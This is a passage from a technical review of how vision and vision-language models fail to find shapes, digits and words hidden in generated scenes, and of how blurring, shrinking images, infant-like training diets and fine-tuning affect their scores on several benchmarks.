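The 22.36% suggests that CLIP's original vectors contain some information about the shapes, but not in a form that a simple final layer can easily use. The 73% shows that the same architecture can learn to represent them much better after 1,000 training steps, and in scenes it never trained on. This is better evidence of generalisation than the Turing Eye Test provides, though all the images still came from one generator and the 16 classes stayed the same. (The Illusory VQA benchmark also uses fine-tuning, on hidden digits, clothes and animals.)

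The museum scenes are a weak point of IllusionBench. In some of them, the generator drew the object as a sculpture instead of hiding it, so untrained CLIP did unusually well on this group.

### Why a shape-biased network can still fail

Shape bias is the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else, and texture bias is the opposite tendency. Researchers usually measure them with the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each image gives one object the texture of another, for example an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, compute the bias in the standard way:

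$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images the network classifies by shape ("airplane") and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number it classifies by texture ("elephant"). Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds 0.90, while most networks score between 0.2 and 0.4.

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue. Suppose a network sees 100 images and names the shape in 9, the texture in 1 and something unrelated in 90. Its shape bias is 0.9, about the same as a four-year-old's, although it recognised the shape in only 9% of the images. A high score shows only that the network usually names the shape when it names either cue.

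Cue-conflict images are also easier in one respect. Each has one object and no scene, so a piece of the object's contour, such as the edge of an aeroplane's wing, may be enough to identify it. In IllusionBench the same piece of contour is also the edge of a roof or a tree, and only the arrangement of many such pieces identifies the aeroplane. Hemmat and colleagues add that the older method for transferring textures often damages the shape, so much that people can't recognise a substantial fraction of the images.

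Results from both tests support the distinction. All 14 VLMs exceeded 30% shape recall on Stylized-ImageNet, a set made by the older method, but most scored between 10% and 30% on IllusionBench. Lu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with transferred textures. This network is among the most shape-biased on the cue-conflict test, but it identified only 14.32% of the hidden shapes.

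### Training on an infant's view of the world

Lu and colleagues suspected that networks make little use of shape because, unlike infants, they get sharp, detailed images from the start of training. They used decades of measurements of human sight, from birth to age 25, to create a "developmental visual diet", a schedule that alters the training images according to a simulated age. All the tests here use unaltered images, whereas researchers have tried blurring IlluChar's hidden-character images at test time.

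The diet has three parts. The part for visual acuity blurs each image by

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100\,x}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels, $w$ is the width of the image and $x$ is acuity on the scale used by opticians. For an image 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision gives a blur of about 9 pixels, which removes most detail, and normal 20/20 vision gives 0.3, which is barely noticeable.

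The part for contrast sensitivity does not simply fade the image. It splits the image into waves of different spatial frequencies and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at an age of $t$ months on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed settings. In the strongest version of the diet, $\beta$ is 0.0001 and $\lambda$ is 100. If sensitivity is 0 at birth, the diet removes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. If sensitivity has reached 0.9 by 200 months, this threshold is 20 times lower than at birth.

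The third part starts with grey images and gradually adds colour.

Lu and colleagues tested the resulting networks on the object set of IllusionBench. They count 6,874 images in the set, ten more than Hemmat and colleagues do. The table compares shape recall.

| Network and training | Shape recall (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.71 |
| ResNet-50, transferred textures | 14.32 |
| CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder | 15.45 |
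| ResNet-50, mildest diet | 16.43 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 16.72 |
| ViT-L, the best vision transformer | 17.13 |
| ResNet-50, strongest diet | 36.21 |

The strongest diet quadrupled ResNet-50's shape recall, although the network had not trained on any hidden shapes. It also lowered scene recall to 20.07%, compared with about 60% in the other models. Each network gave only one answer per image, so an ordinary network may have detected some shapes but ranked the scene higher. But the network on the strongest diet gave neither the right shape nor the right scene for about 44% of the images, so its gain didn't come simply from replacing correct scene answers with correct shape answers.

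These numbers are not comparable with those of Hemmat and colleagues, because the networks chose among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which Lu and colleagues then mapped to the 16 shapes and 11 scenes. Lu and colleagues also report that their network beat GPT-4o (15.17%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.24%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.47%). They write that they explicitly instructed these models to look for the shape, but the prompt in their methods section only asks the model to act as an ImageNet classifier and doesn't mention a hidden shape. A scene label is a sensible answer to that prompt for someone who hasn't been told about the dolphin. The comparison with VLMs is therefore unfair, and GPT-4o's 35.1% under the more informative prompt suggests that the instructions matter a lot.

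### Which parts of the diet mattered

Lu and colleagues trained networks on every combination of the three parts, using a middle version of the diet. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. Blur alone raised it to 0.41, blur and colour together to 0.44, contrast alone to 0.73 and all three parts to 0.85. They explain the effect of contrast by the difference between strong and weak low-frequency waves. Strong ones carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little beyond uniform texture, and blurring keeps both.

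This account is plausible, but blur and contrast are not cleanly separate. Fine detail in photographs tends to have low contrast, so the contrast threshold probably removes much of it too. A network on the contrast diet would then be trained on images with little fine detail, so its good result would not show that detail is unimportant.

The order of the images also mattered. The network ended up with a lower shape bias when Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that it saw the same kinds of alteration in random rather than natural order. Some of the benefit therefore comes from starting with poor vision and improving, not just from seeing varied images.

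All of these comparisons use the cue-conflict test, and shape bias doesn't reliably predict recall on IllusionBench. The mildest diet roughly doubled shape bias to 0.70 in networks trained on another large photo collection and slightly improved their ordinary accuracy, but it did no better than CLIP on IllusionBench. Contrast may well be the most important part for hidden shapes too, but the study doesn't establish this.

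### Training history or architecture

The results are strong evidence that training causes much of ResNet-50's failure. The same architecture scored 8.71% and 36.21% with different training, so the architecture can't have limited it to the lower score. CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, which has a nearly identical design, rose to 73% after fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, CLIP's training brought that encoder to about the level of ViT-L, so changing the training helped roughly as much as switching to a large transformer.

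Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion with a matching task. A model is given one shape and has to find it among three panels. When the shape was rotated and both it and the background had new textures, every VLM scored below 80%, while people and small networks trained on the task scored 100%. They conclude that training methods and data are the main barrier, but their evidence for this is weaker because the small networks differ from the VLMs in both training and architecture.

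Training alone may not explain the whole gap between people and machines. Even with the best diet, the network failed to name almost 64% of the hidden shapes. Architecture also affects how much a network learns from a given set of images, so a different design might have gained more from the same diet. Lu and colleagues found that a version of the diet raised shape bias in all eight other architectures they tried, including transformers, but they report hidden-shape results for the diet only with ResNet-50.

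The success of infant-like training does not show that people find hidden shapes because they had blurry vision as babies. Infants also move, handle objects and see them from changing angles, and any of these could matter. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes one such factor by training networks on continuous video that goes from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. Its tests include cue conflict and silhouettes, but a silhouette is in plain view, so recognising one would not show that a network can find a shape formed by the parts of a scene.

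It is still unclear whether the diet would help VLMs. An encoder trained on it might pass better information about shapes to the language model, but the fall in scene recall suggests that it might also pass on less about the scene. Lu and colleagues tested their networks only as image classifiers, so they did not measure this trade-off in a model that answers questions about both.

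## Illusory VQA: digits, clothes and animals hidden in scenes

In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested whether blurring an image first or training a model on similar images helps it find a hidden pattern, using the same kinds of image for both methods. VQA stands for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about a picture. The researchers first posted the work in 2024, so their scores describe models from that year or earlier.

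### The four datasets

A language model wrote the scene descriptions, and a version of ControlNet generated each scene around a guiding image of the hidden item. The digits came from MNIST, the collection that Fan and Zeng turned into gratings. The clothes came from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small grey pictures of garments, shoes and bags. For the animals, the team first made plain pictures with SDXL-Lightning, a fast image generator. The sizes below come from *This Visual Illusions Benchmark Makes Me Question the Power of VLMs*, a blog post by Voxel51, which makes software for managing image data.

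| Dataset | Hidden item | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IllusionMNIST | One of ten digits | 3,960 | 1,219 |
| IllusionFashionMNIST | One of ten kinds of clothing or accessory | 3,300 | 1,267 |
| IllusionAnimals | One of ten animals | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| IllusionChar | A string of three to five characters | 9,900 | 3,300 |

The first three datasets also contain images with nothing hidden in them, for which the correct answer is "No illusion". The prompt mentions that the image may contain an illusion and lists all eleven answers, so a random guess is right about 9.1% of the time. For the plain pictures of digits, clothes and animals, the prompt lists only the ten real classes and doesn't mention illusions.

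### Scores on the unfiltered images

On hidden digits, GPT-4o scored 37.47% and people scored 96.69%. LLaVA, an open VLM, scored 9.02% (110 of 1,219 images). If the eleven classes are roughly equally common, answering "No illusion" every time would have scored about the same.

Hidden animals were also hard for the models to identify. BLIP-2, an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model, scored 32.64%, compared with 93.03% for people. CLIP scored 42.64%. It picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's vector instead of writing an answer, so its errors can't come from misinterpreting a question or describing the scenery.

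The supplement to *Illusory VQA* breaks down GPT-4o's answers by class and shows that the model did worse on nearly every digit, garment and animal when the item was hidden in a scene.

### How the filter works

Rostamkhani and colleagues modelled their filter on the way people half-close their eyes to find a hidden picture. It applies five operations with the same settings to every image:

1. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 61 by 61 block around it, with nearby pixels counting more.
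2. A second blur takes a plain average over a 20 by 20 block.
3. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a 5 by 5 block, which removes isolated specks.
4. A conversion to greyscale discards the colour.
5. A sharpening step multiplies each pixel by 13, then subtracts twice the value of each of its four direct neighbours and once the value of each of its four diagonal neighbours.

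The first blur does much of the work. At this block size, the software library they used sets the width of the blur, $\sigma$, to 9.5 pixels. For stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels, a Gaussian blur keeps this fraction of the contrast:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{p^2}\right)$$

Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep about 1% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 200 pixels keep about 96%. A brick wall or a canopy of leaves would mostly vanish, but a digit several hundred pixels tall would survive.

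Sharpening strengthens whatever differences remain after the blurring. It can't bring the bricks back, because the earlier steps have already removed them. The weights add up to 1, so an even grey area stays the same, but a pixel with a value of 102 surrounded by pixels of 100 becomes 126.

### What the filter gains and costs

With the filter, BLIP-2's accuracy on hidden animals rose from 32.64% to 93.73% without any training. The model could evidently recognise a rooster or a snake from a blurry grey shape. It had failed on the original images because the surface scene interfered.

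The filter also helps newer models. In March 2026, Tu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open VLM, on three of the datasets. The filter raised its score from 34.0% to 93.5% on animals, from 22.0% to 71.5% on digits and from 8.5% to 50.5% on clothes. The unfiltered scores give little sign that newer models can solve the problem without the filter, but results from a model this small can't be extended to the largest commercial ones.

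Clothes remained the hardest of the three categories, probably because several garments have nearly the same outline. The list includes a pullover, a coat, a shirt and a T-shirt, and heavy blurring removes the collars and buttons that might distinguish them. Animals such as a snake and an elephant still have very different shapes when blurred.

Voxel51 also tested Moondream2, another small VLM, on hidden animals, using a prompt that gave no hint of an illusion. It scored 41.95% without the filter and 90.2% with it. The unfiltered score is somewhat doubtful because Voxel51 also writes in the text of the post that Moondream2 got none of the hidden animals right. The filtered score is less doubtful and agrees with the results for BLIP-2 and Qwen.

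The filter is too destructive to use on every image. Tu and colleagues applied it to three standard sets of questions about ordinary pictures, again with Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 14.5% on SimpleVQA, which asks for facts; from 71.0% to 26.5% on MMStar, a broad test of visual understanding; and from 70.0% to 45.5% on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. A system that used only filtered images would find more hidden animals but answer far fewer ordinary questions correctly. It would need either to keep the original image alongside the filtered one or to know in advance which images to filter.

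The filter sometimes leads to wrong answers even on images with hidden patterns. Rostamkhani and colleagues show examples from all four datasets that GPT-4o answered correctly before filtering and incorrectly afterwards.

### Fine-tuning without the filter

Rostamkhani and colleagues also fine-tuned several models, including CLIP, on the training images. CLIP went through each training set three times in batches of six images, for fewer than 2,000 updates. The table shows CLIP's accuracy on the test images in per cent. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) compares the same fine-tuned model's scores, with and without the filter, to human scores. The Qwen rows are from Tu and colleagues.

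| | Digits | Clothes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.69 | 74.60 | 93.03 |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 91.80 | 83.90 | 94.36 |
| CLIP after fine-tuning, filtered images | 91.55 | 82.00 | 88.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no fine-tuning | 22.0 | 8.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no fine-tuning, filtered images | 71.5 | 50.5 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuned CLIP did nearly as well as people on digits and better than people on clothes, without any blurring of the images. As with the hidden shapes of Hemmat and colleagues, training was enough for the architecture to represent the patterns, even though its grid was very coarse. According to Voxel51, the version of CLIP in the study cuts an image into patches 32 pixels wide. At the model's usual input width of 224 pixels, that gives a 7 by 7 grid for both the hidden digit and the whole surface scene.

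Before any further training, CLIP scored 42.64% on hidden animals, more than four times the chance rate. Its original vectors therefore hold some information about hidden patterns, as the last-layer training by Hemmat and colleagues also suggested.

Voxel51 tried to reproduce CLIP's scores on the animals, including that 42.64%, and couldn't. In its post, it blames a setting in the original code that divides every similarity score by 0.01 before converting the scores to probabilities. But this can't affect accuracy, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which label comes first. More likely causes are that Voxel51 added "illusion animal" to its label prompts for the unfiltered images and that it used a different selection of images, evaluating 2,000 when the official test set has 1,100.

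After fine-tuning, the filter no longer helped CLIP and lowered its score on animals by almost six points. Part of the drop must come from unfamiliarity, because the model had trained on sharp colour images and was then given blurred grey ones. Still, the comparison suggests that training and filtering solve the same problem. Once an encoder has learned to pick out the coarse layout, it doesn't need the detail removed, and blurring only takes away information it could have used.

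How far the learning carries over is less certain. The training and test images came from the same generator and used the same eleven answers. When Hemmat and colleagues fine-tuned a different version of CLIP and tested it on new kinds of scene, it reached 73%, well short of the scores here. The two experiments differ in too many ways to put a number on the cost of unfamiliar scenes, but 91.80% is probably flattering as an estimate of how the digit reader would do on images from elsewhere. (Chen and Soydaner later reached 96.0% on the digits, 85.5% on the clothes and 97.6% on the animals by training a model to choose among several processed copies of each image.)

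### Scoring the hidden characters

IllusionChar has no list of answers to choose from. The model has to type the string it sees, and Rostamkhani and colleagues measure its mistakes in two ways. The character error rate is

$$\text{CER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of characters that one would have to substitute, delete or insert to turn one string into the other, using as few changes as possible, and $N$ is the length of the correct string. The word error rate uses the same formula but counts whole words.

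If the hidden string is "K7RD" and the model outputs "K1RD", one character in four is wrong, so the character error rate is 25%. The word error rate is 100% because the whole string counts as a single word.

Both rates can exceed 100%, because $N$ is the number of characters or words in the correct string, and a model's answer can be much longer. Under this dataset's prompt, a model should reply "No illusion" if it can't detect a string. Scored character by character against "K7RD", that reply would have 4 substitutions and 7 extra characters, for a character error rate of 275%. A few long wrong answers can therefore dominate an average, and a model that describes the scenery gets a far worse score than one that writes nothing, even though neither has read the string.

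Three human annotators also found these images hard, with word error rates of 31.11% to 32.50% and character error rates of 12.07% to 14.11%. If they misread each character independently with a probability of 13%, they would get about 34% of three-character strings and 50% of five-character strings wrong. The actual word error rates are lower, which suggests that the mistakes cluster in certain images that people can barely read. A model's failure on those images is not evidence that its vision differs from human vision.

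### How much the human comparison can bear

Four people aged 22 to 24 provided all the human scores, three for each dataset. They saw about a tenth of the test images. Their scores are percentages of 121 images of digits, 126 of clothes and 110 of animals.

The samples are too small to support the claim by Rostamkhani and colleagues that BLIP-2 outperformed humans on animals. Its lead of 0.7 percentage points is less than one image in 110, and one of the three annotators scored 94.55%, above the model. BLIP-2 also had the benefit of filtered images, while the annotators worked from the originals.

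CLIP's lead on clothes is larger. It scored 83.90%, while the annotators scored 69.84%, 73.02% and 80.95%, although the best of them was only about four images short of CLIP's rate. The lead may have little to do with seeing, because CLIP had learned from thousands of labelled examples which clothes in this collection are labelled coats and which are labelled pullovers. The supplement to *Illusory VQA* gives no human scores for plain pictures of the clothes, so there is no way to tell how many human errors came from the hiding and how many from the labels.

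After choosing an answer, the annotators also saw the correct label and said whether they could find it in the image. This is a reasonable check that the generator had not completely erased the item, but a weak test of whether people could spot it without being told what to look for.

GPT-4o answered only 22.27% of the plain digit images, so it lacks a sound control on digits. The supplement describes its performance on plain images as reasonably good in every class, presumably counting only the images it answered. Whatever went wrong on the plain digits may also have lowered its score of 37.47% on the hidden ones, so hiding may not account for all of the 59-point gap between GPT-4o and people.

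The "No illusion" images are an improvement on collections in which every picture hides something, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how models handle them because they make up only about one image in eleven. A model could wrongly report a hidden item in every one of these images, name every hidden item in the others correctly and still score about 91%. BLIP-2's 93.73% on filtered animals is high enough to show that it recognised at least some of the "No illusion" images, but CLIP's 83.90% on clothes is too low to show this.

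The three datasets with fixed answers are also fairly easy. Each patterned image hides a single large item, which suits a filter with one fixed strength, and the model only has to tell that item from nine others. A tall, thin blur is enough to pick out a 1 from a list of digits, but not to read it on a licence plate.

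## HC-Bench: what shrinking the image reveals

In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) shrank the images, a simpler remedy than the five-step filter of *Illusory VQA*. Their test set, HC-Bench, provides no list of answers, so a model must name the hidden word or object itself. Eleven VLMs almost never did so with the original images, but all scored above 90% with copies between 32 and 128 pixels across. A later test confirmed the failure on the original images but found a much smaller improvement from shrinking.

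### The images

HC-Bench has 112 images, 56 with hidden text and 56 with hidden objects. Half of the texts use the Latin alphabet, and the rest use Chinese characters and other scripts. The objects come from seven classes, including faces, animals and vehicles. Half of the items in each group are common, such as "Mars" or a cat, and half are rarer, such as "saccharine" or Cologne Cathedral. Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for common and rarer items.

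A language model wrote the scene descriptions, and Stable Diffusion generated the images with a version of ControlNet made for QR codes. The team kept the strength of the guiding image between 1.2 and 1.4. They write that people could not perceive the hidden content below 1.2 and that the pictures looked unnatural above 1.4. But they did not recruit anyone to take the test, so they have no human score to support their claim that shrinking the images brings models to human level.

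### From an open question to worked examples

The models got four kinds of help with the original images:

1. An open question asked what was in the image and whether it had any hidden text or other hidden content.
2. If that failed, a follow-up question named the answer, for example by asking whether "POLO" was in the image.
3. An instruction told the model to adjust the contrast or brightness and to zoom in or out.
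4. Worked examples showed original images, processed copies and the correct answers.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the open question, the follow-up and the shrunken copies.

| Model | Open question, text | Open question, objects | Answer named, text | Answer named, objects | Shrunken, text | Shrunken, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
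| Grok 3 | 0 | 5.36 | 0 | 8.93 | 98.21 | 100 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.71 | 96.43 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 3.57 | 98.21 | 100 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.07 | 98.21 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.43 | 98.21 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.64 | 91.07 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.78 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 100 | 96.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.78 | 1.78 | 5.36 | 3.57 | 100 | 100 |
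| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92.86 | 94.64 |

Grok 3 had the best score on the open question, 5.36%, or three objects out of 56. The instruction to zoom raised Qwen2-VL-72B's count by one object and no other model's. Worked examples raised Qwen2-VL-72B's count by one and Mistral's by three.

The follow-up is a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is always "yes", so high scores would not have been good evidence that the models saw the hidden pattern. The near-zero scores show that the models kept answering "no" even though the question stated what was hidden.

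The failure of the zoom instruction is less surprising. In most VLMs, the encoder processes the image without access to the question, so an instruction to zoom out doesn't change the image vectors. The language model can give some vectors more weight than others, but it can't obtain the vectors that a smaller image would produce.

Shrinking the images changes the vectors, and the scores in the last two columns are very high. In the abstract, Li and colleagues claim an accuracy of over 99%, but only five of the eleven models pass that mark across both halves of the set, and the average is 97.6%.

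### A later test with a smaller gain

*ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the shrinking with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asking the same open question about the 56 hidden objects and the 28 Latin words. The table shows accuracy in per cent at each width.

| Width of the image | Objects | Latin text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 128 pixels | 17.9 | 46.4 |
| 85 pixels | 26.8 | 57.1 |
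| 64 pixels | 28.6 | 50.0 |
| 40 pixels | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| 32 pixels | 21.4 | 28.6 |

At the best widths, shrinking the images raised accuracy eightfold on objects and sixteenfold on text. Accuracy was still far below the 96.43% and 100% that the older Qwen2-VL-7B reached in the original study.

Stricter scoring probably explains part of the difference on objects. Li and colleagues had people judge the answers and accepted a general category such as "face". The later test automatically checks for the specific name, and 14 of the objects have proper names or non-English labels. On text, the later test is if anything more lenient, because it accepts any answer that contains the right word, while the original study required an exact match.

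Two features of the original procedure may have raised its scores. Li and colleagues write that whenever the open question failed, they asked the follow-up question, which names the answer. They do not report how many of the successes on shrunken images came only after this hint. They also give a range of sizes rather than one size, so they may have counted an image as solved if any size in the range worked. The two tests also used different models, and Liu and colleagues do not attribute the gap to a single cause. Still, near-perfect accuracy seems too much to expect from a system that shrinks every image to one width and asks one question without a hint.

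The gain also depends heavily on how strongly the generator followed the guiding image. Liu and colleagues made a larger set, FreqBlind, with 6,000 images. Half contain outlines of animals and objects, and half contain four-letter strings, of which 25 are real words and 25 are pronounceable non-words. They generated each target in 20 scenes at three strengths. With copies 40 pixels wide, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored as follows, in per cent:

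| Strength of the guiding image | Outlines, original | Outlines, shrunken | Strings, original | Strings, shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 18.1 | 0.7 | 68.8 |
| 2.0 | 12.3 | 37.4 | 6.9 | 82.9 |

The same model named 78% of the outlines and read 80% of the strings in a sample of the guiding images, shown without a scene around them. At the highest strength, shrinking therefore removed essentially all the difficulty that hiding had added for the strings, but only about two-fifths of the added difficulty for the outlines.

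The model's knowledge of words also contributes to these scores. HC-Bench uses real words, so a model that makes out most of the letters in a small copy can often guess the rest. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with anagrams in the same font, accuracy on the shrunken copies fell by 34.8 percentage points, though some of the drop may be due to the change in each word's overall shape.

### The right size depends on the pattern

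The recommended range of 32 to 128 pixels comes from a single image with the words "New York" hidden in it. Li and colleagues showed it to five models at several sizes. All five read the words between 32 and 128 pixels, three also read them between 8 and 32, and none read them above 128. This is a sensible way to find a size for one picture, but other pictures may need a different one.

Suppose a word fills an image 1,024 pixels wide, its strokes are 50 pixels thick, and the leaves in the scene form a texture that repeats every 20 pixels. Shrinking the image to 64 pixels wide divides each of these lengths by 16. The strokes are now about 3 pixels thick and the word is still legible, while the texture repeats roughly once per pixel and averages out to grey. At 16 pixels wide, the strokes are thinner than one pixel and the word disappears too.

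If the same word is a quarter as large, its strokes are 12.5 pixels thick in the original and less than one pixel thick in the 64-pixel copy. The copy must be about 256 pixels wide to keep them 3 pixels thick, but at that size the leaves still repeat every 5 pixels and may interfere with recognition. No copy size works well for such a word, because its strokes are too close in scale to the texture.

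The results on HC-Bench fit this reasoning. Accuracy was highest at 85 pixels for text and at 40 to 64 pixels for objects, as one would expect if thin strokes need more pixels than a bulky silhouette. The difference for objects is small, since each image counts for 1.8 percentage points, but accuracy on text clearly fell as the copies shrank below 64 pixels. The few failures Li and colleagues report in their own test include Chinese characters whose thin strokes merged.

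A system that doesn't know the pattern's size in advance can try several image sizes. Tu and colleagues show the model several sizes at once. Chen and Soydaner report that questioning a model about seven processed versions of each image worked better on HC-Bench than shrinking the image, but they counted an image as solved if any of the seven answers was right.

### Why shrinking helps

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to repetition among the image vectors. They treat two vectors as repeats if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, exceeds 0.95. They found about 1,000 repeated vectors in an original image and about 10 in a shrunken one. In their account, the many near-identical vectors from leaves or bricks draw the model's attention away from the hidden pattern.

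But a smaller image produces fewer vectors overall, so the number of repeats would fall even if their proportion stayed the same. The paper illustrates its account with 666 consecutive vectors for a 1,024-pixel image, 10 for a 128-pixel copy and 6 for a 32-pixel copy. Qwen2-VL, one of the models in the study, produces one vector for each block of 28 by 28 pixels. A picture twice as wide as it is high would produce 37 × 18 = 666 vectors at a width of 1,024 pixels and 5 × 2 = 10 at a width of 128. The paper's numbers are therefore probably total counts of image vectors, in which case they aren't evidence about repetition.

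Blurring at full size is a better test, because it removes the texture without changing the number of vectors. It probably makes neighbouring vectors more alike, so it should not help if repetition were the problem. But Liu and colleagues found that, averaged over the three strengths in FreqBlind, a blur with a width ($\sigma$) of 8 pixels raised accuracy on outlines from 6.3% to 34.8%, compared with 19.4% for the 40-pixel copies. On strings, accuracy reached 59.8% with the blur, compared with 53.6% for the copies.

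Peng and colleagues' result with Qwen3.5-9B supports the same conclusion. That model improved when it received a small copy alongside the original, even though all the vectors from the original were still there. The simplest explanation for both results is that the models need at least one version of the image in which fine texture doesn't dominate. Repetition may still matter somewhat in very large images, but the evidence is weak.

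The need to remove texture also explains why adjusting the contrast failed. Li and colleagues wanted to imitate squinting, but they modelled it as a change in brightness and contrast instead of a blur. They tried three such settings on the "New York" image, plus a combination of edge detection, colour separation and contrast equalisation. Five models made 20 attempts in total, and the only success was Qwen2-VL-7B with the combination.

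In the earlier row of grey pixels, the texture is twice as strong as the figure, and doubling the contrast doesn't change that ratio. Edge detection has a similar problem because it marks abrupt changes in brightness, and a brick wall is full of them. At the lowest strength in FreqBlind, Liu and colleagues found that edge detection and contrast equalisation left accuracy on outlines between 1% and 2%, about the same as for the original images. A blur of 16 pixels raised it to 15%.

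### Images with nothing hidden

Every image in HC-Bench hides something, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model reports hidden content in a shrunken copy of an ordinary picture. Liu and colleagues measured this with a prompt that told the model an animal or object was hidden but allowed it to answer "none". With 40-pixel copies, the model named something in 10.5% of 10,000 ordinary photographs, 2.3% of generated scenes with no guiding image, and 1.3% of scenes with dense textures, such as gravel or foliage. The photographs may have caused more false alarms because many show a large animal or object that remains recognisable when shrunk.

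When images contained a hidden outline at the lowest strength, the model named something in 3.5% of cases and gave the right name in 0.7%. It reported hidden objects three times as often in ordinary photographs. Shrinking works poorly at this strength even when the prompt doesn't offer "none", so we can infer little from this comparison about more visible patterns. But a moderation system mostly receives ordinary photographs, and a false-alarm rate of 10.5% would produce many wrong reports.

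Liu and colleagues propose a trained alternative to shrinking, called ControlTrace. They generated 12,000 images from simple icons and trained a small network on 9,600 of them to predict the guiding image from the finished picture. A VLM then names what the predicted image shows. Across the three strengths, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy to 60.2% on outlines and 61.6% on strings. On the faintest outlines it reached 45.4%, compared with 2.8% for shrinking. False alarm rates on the four kinds of image with nothing meaningful hidden ranged from 2.9% to 5.3%.

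How well the network works depends on which generator made the images, though. On images from a different ControlNet, also made for QR codes, the network's accuracy on outlines fell to 4.8%, below the 12.2% for plain shrinking. It seems to have learned the traces that one ControlNet leaves in a scene. Shrinking is cruder, but it isn't tuned to a particular generator.

### Whether models look again

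A person who suspects a hidden word can step back and check. In the tests so far, researchers did the equivalent for the model by preparing a smaller or blurrier copy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents *ActiveVision*, a benchmark of tasks that require models to look at an image repeatedly as they reason, though none of its images hides a pattern.

The benchmark has 17 tasks with five images each:

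- Scanning tasks ask for a count of many scattered things, such as separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph.
- Tracing tasks ask the viewer to follow a path, such as a tangled rope, and list the labels along it.
- Comparison tasks ask the viewer to match or compare shapes in different parts of the image, such as scraps of fabric with the same outline as a template.

A program first draws the exact layout, so the correct answer is known, and an image generator then redraws it as a realistic photograph. The redrawing could have changed some answers, but three people averaged 96.1%, so nearly all the images must still be answerable. They took about 34 seconds per image.

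GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the six models at 10.6%, or 9 images out of 85, and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the cost per image rose almost a hundredfold, but the score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, it scored the same as when given only the question, without the image.

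The scoring accepts only exactly correct answers, so a model that lists nine of ten labels gets no credit. But near misses don't explain the low scores on tracing. On three tasks that require an ordered list, most answers went wrong within the first two steps, and no model completed any path correctly.

When asked to find differences between two panels, the models usually reported none. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and raised no false alarms. Models on HC-Bench similarly denied that an image contained a word, even after being asked about that specific word. In both cases, the models seem to answer "no" by default when they can't find what they are asked about.

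Like the HC-Bench results, these results from July 2026 show that more thinking or a better-worded request does little to make up for visual information the model hasn't obtained.

### Models that process images with their own code

Zhang and colleagues also ran coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs and look at the resulting images. Each agent worked in a fresh environment that contained only the image and the question.

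| Model | All tasks, no tools | All tasks, with code | Tracing, no tools | Tracing, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 85 | 32 of 85 | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 of 85 | 21 of 85 | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 of 85 | 43 of 85 | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Code helped most with comparisons, where a program can cut out a shape and measure how well it matches another. It often failed when it had to separate a line from a realistic background. In one task, the agent had to count the enclosed areas in a network of beads and threads lying on cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, that count equals the threads minus the beads, plus one. The image had 77 threads and 68 beads, so the answer was 10. The agent's program confused the network with the cracks between the stones and found 67 threads and 56 beads, which gave 12.

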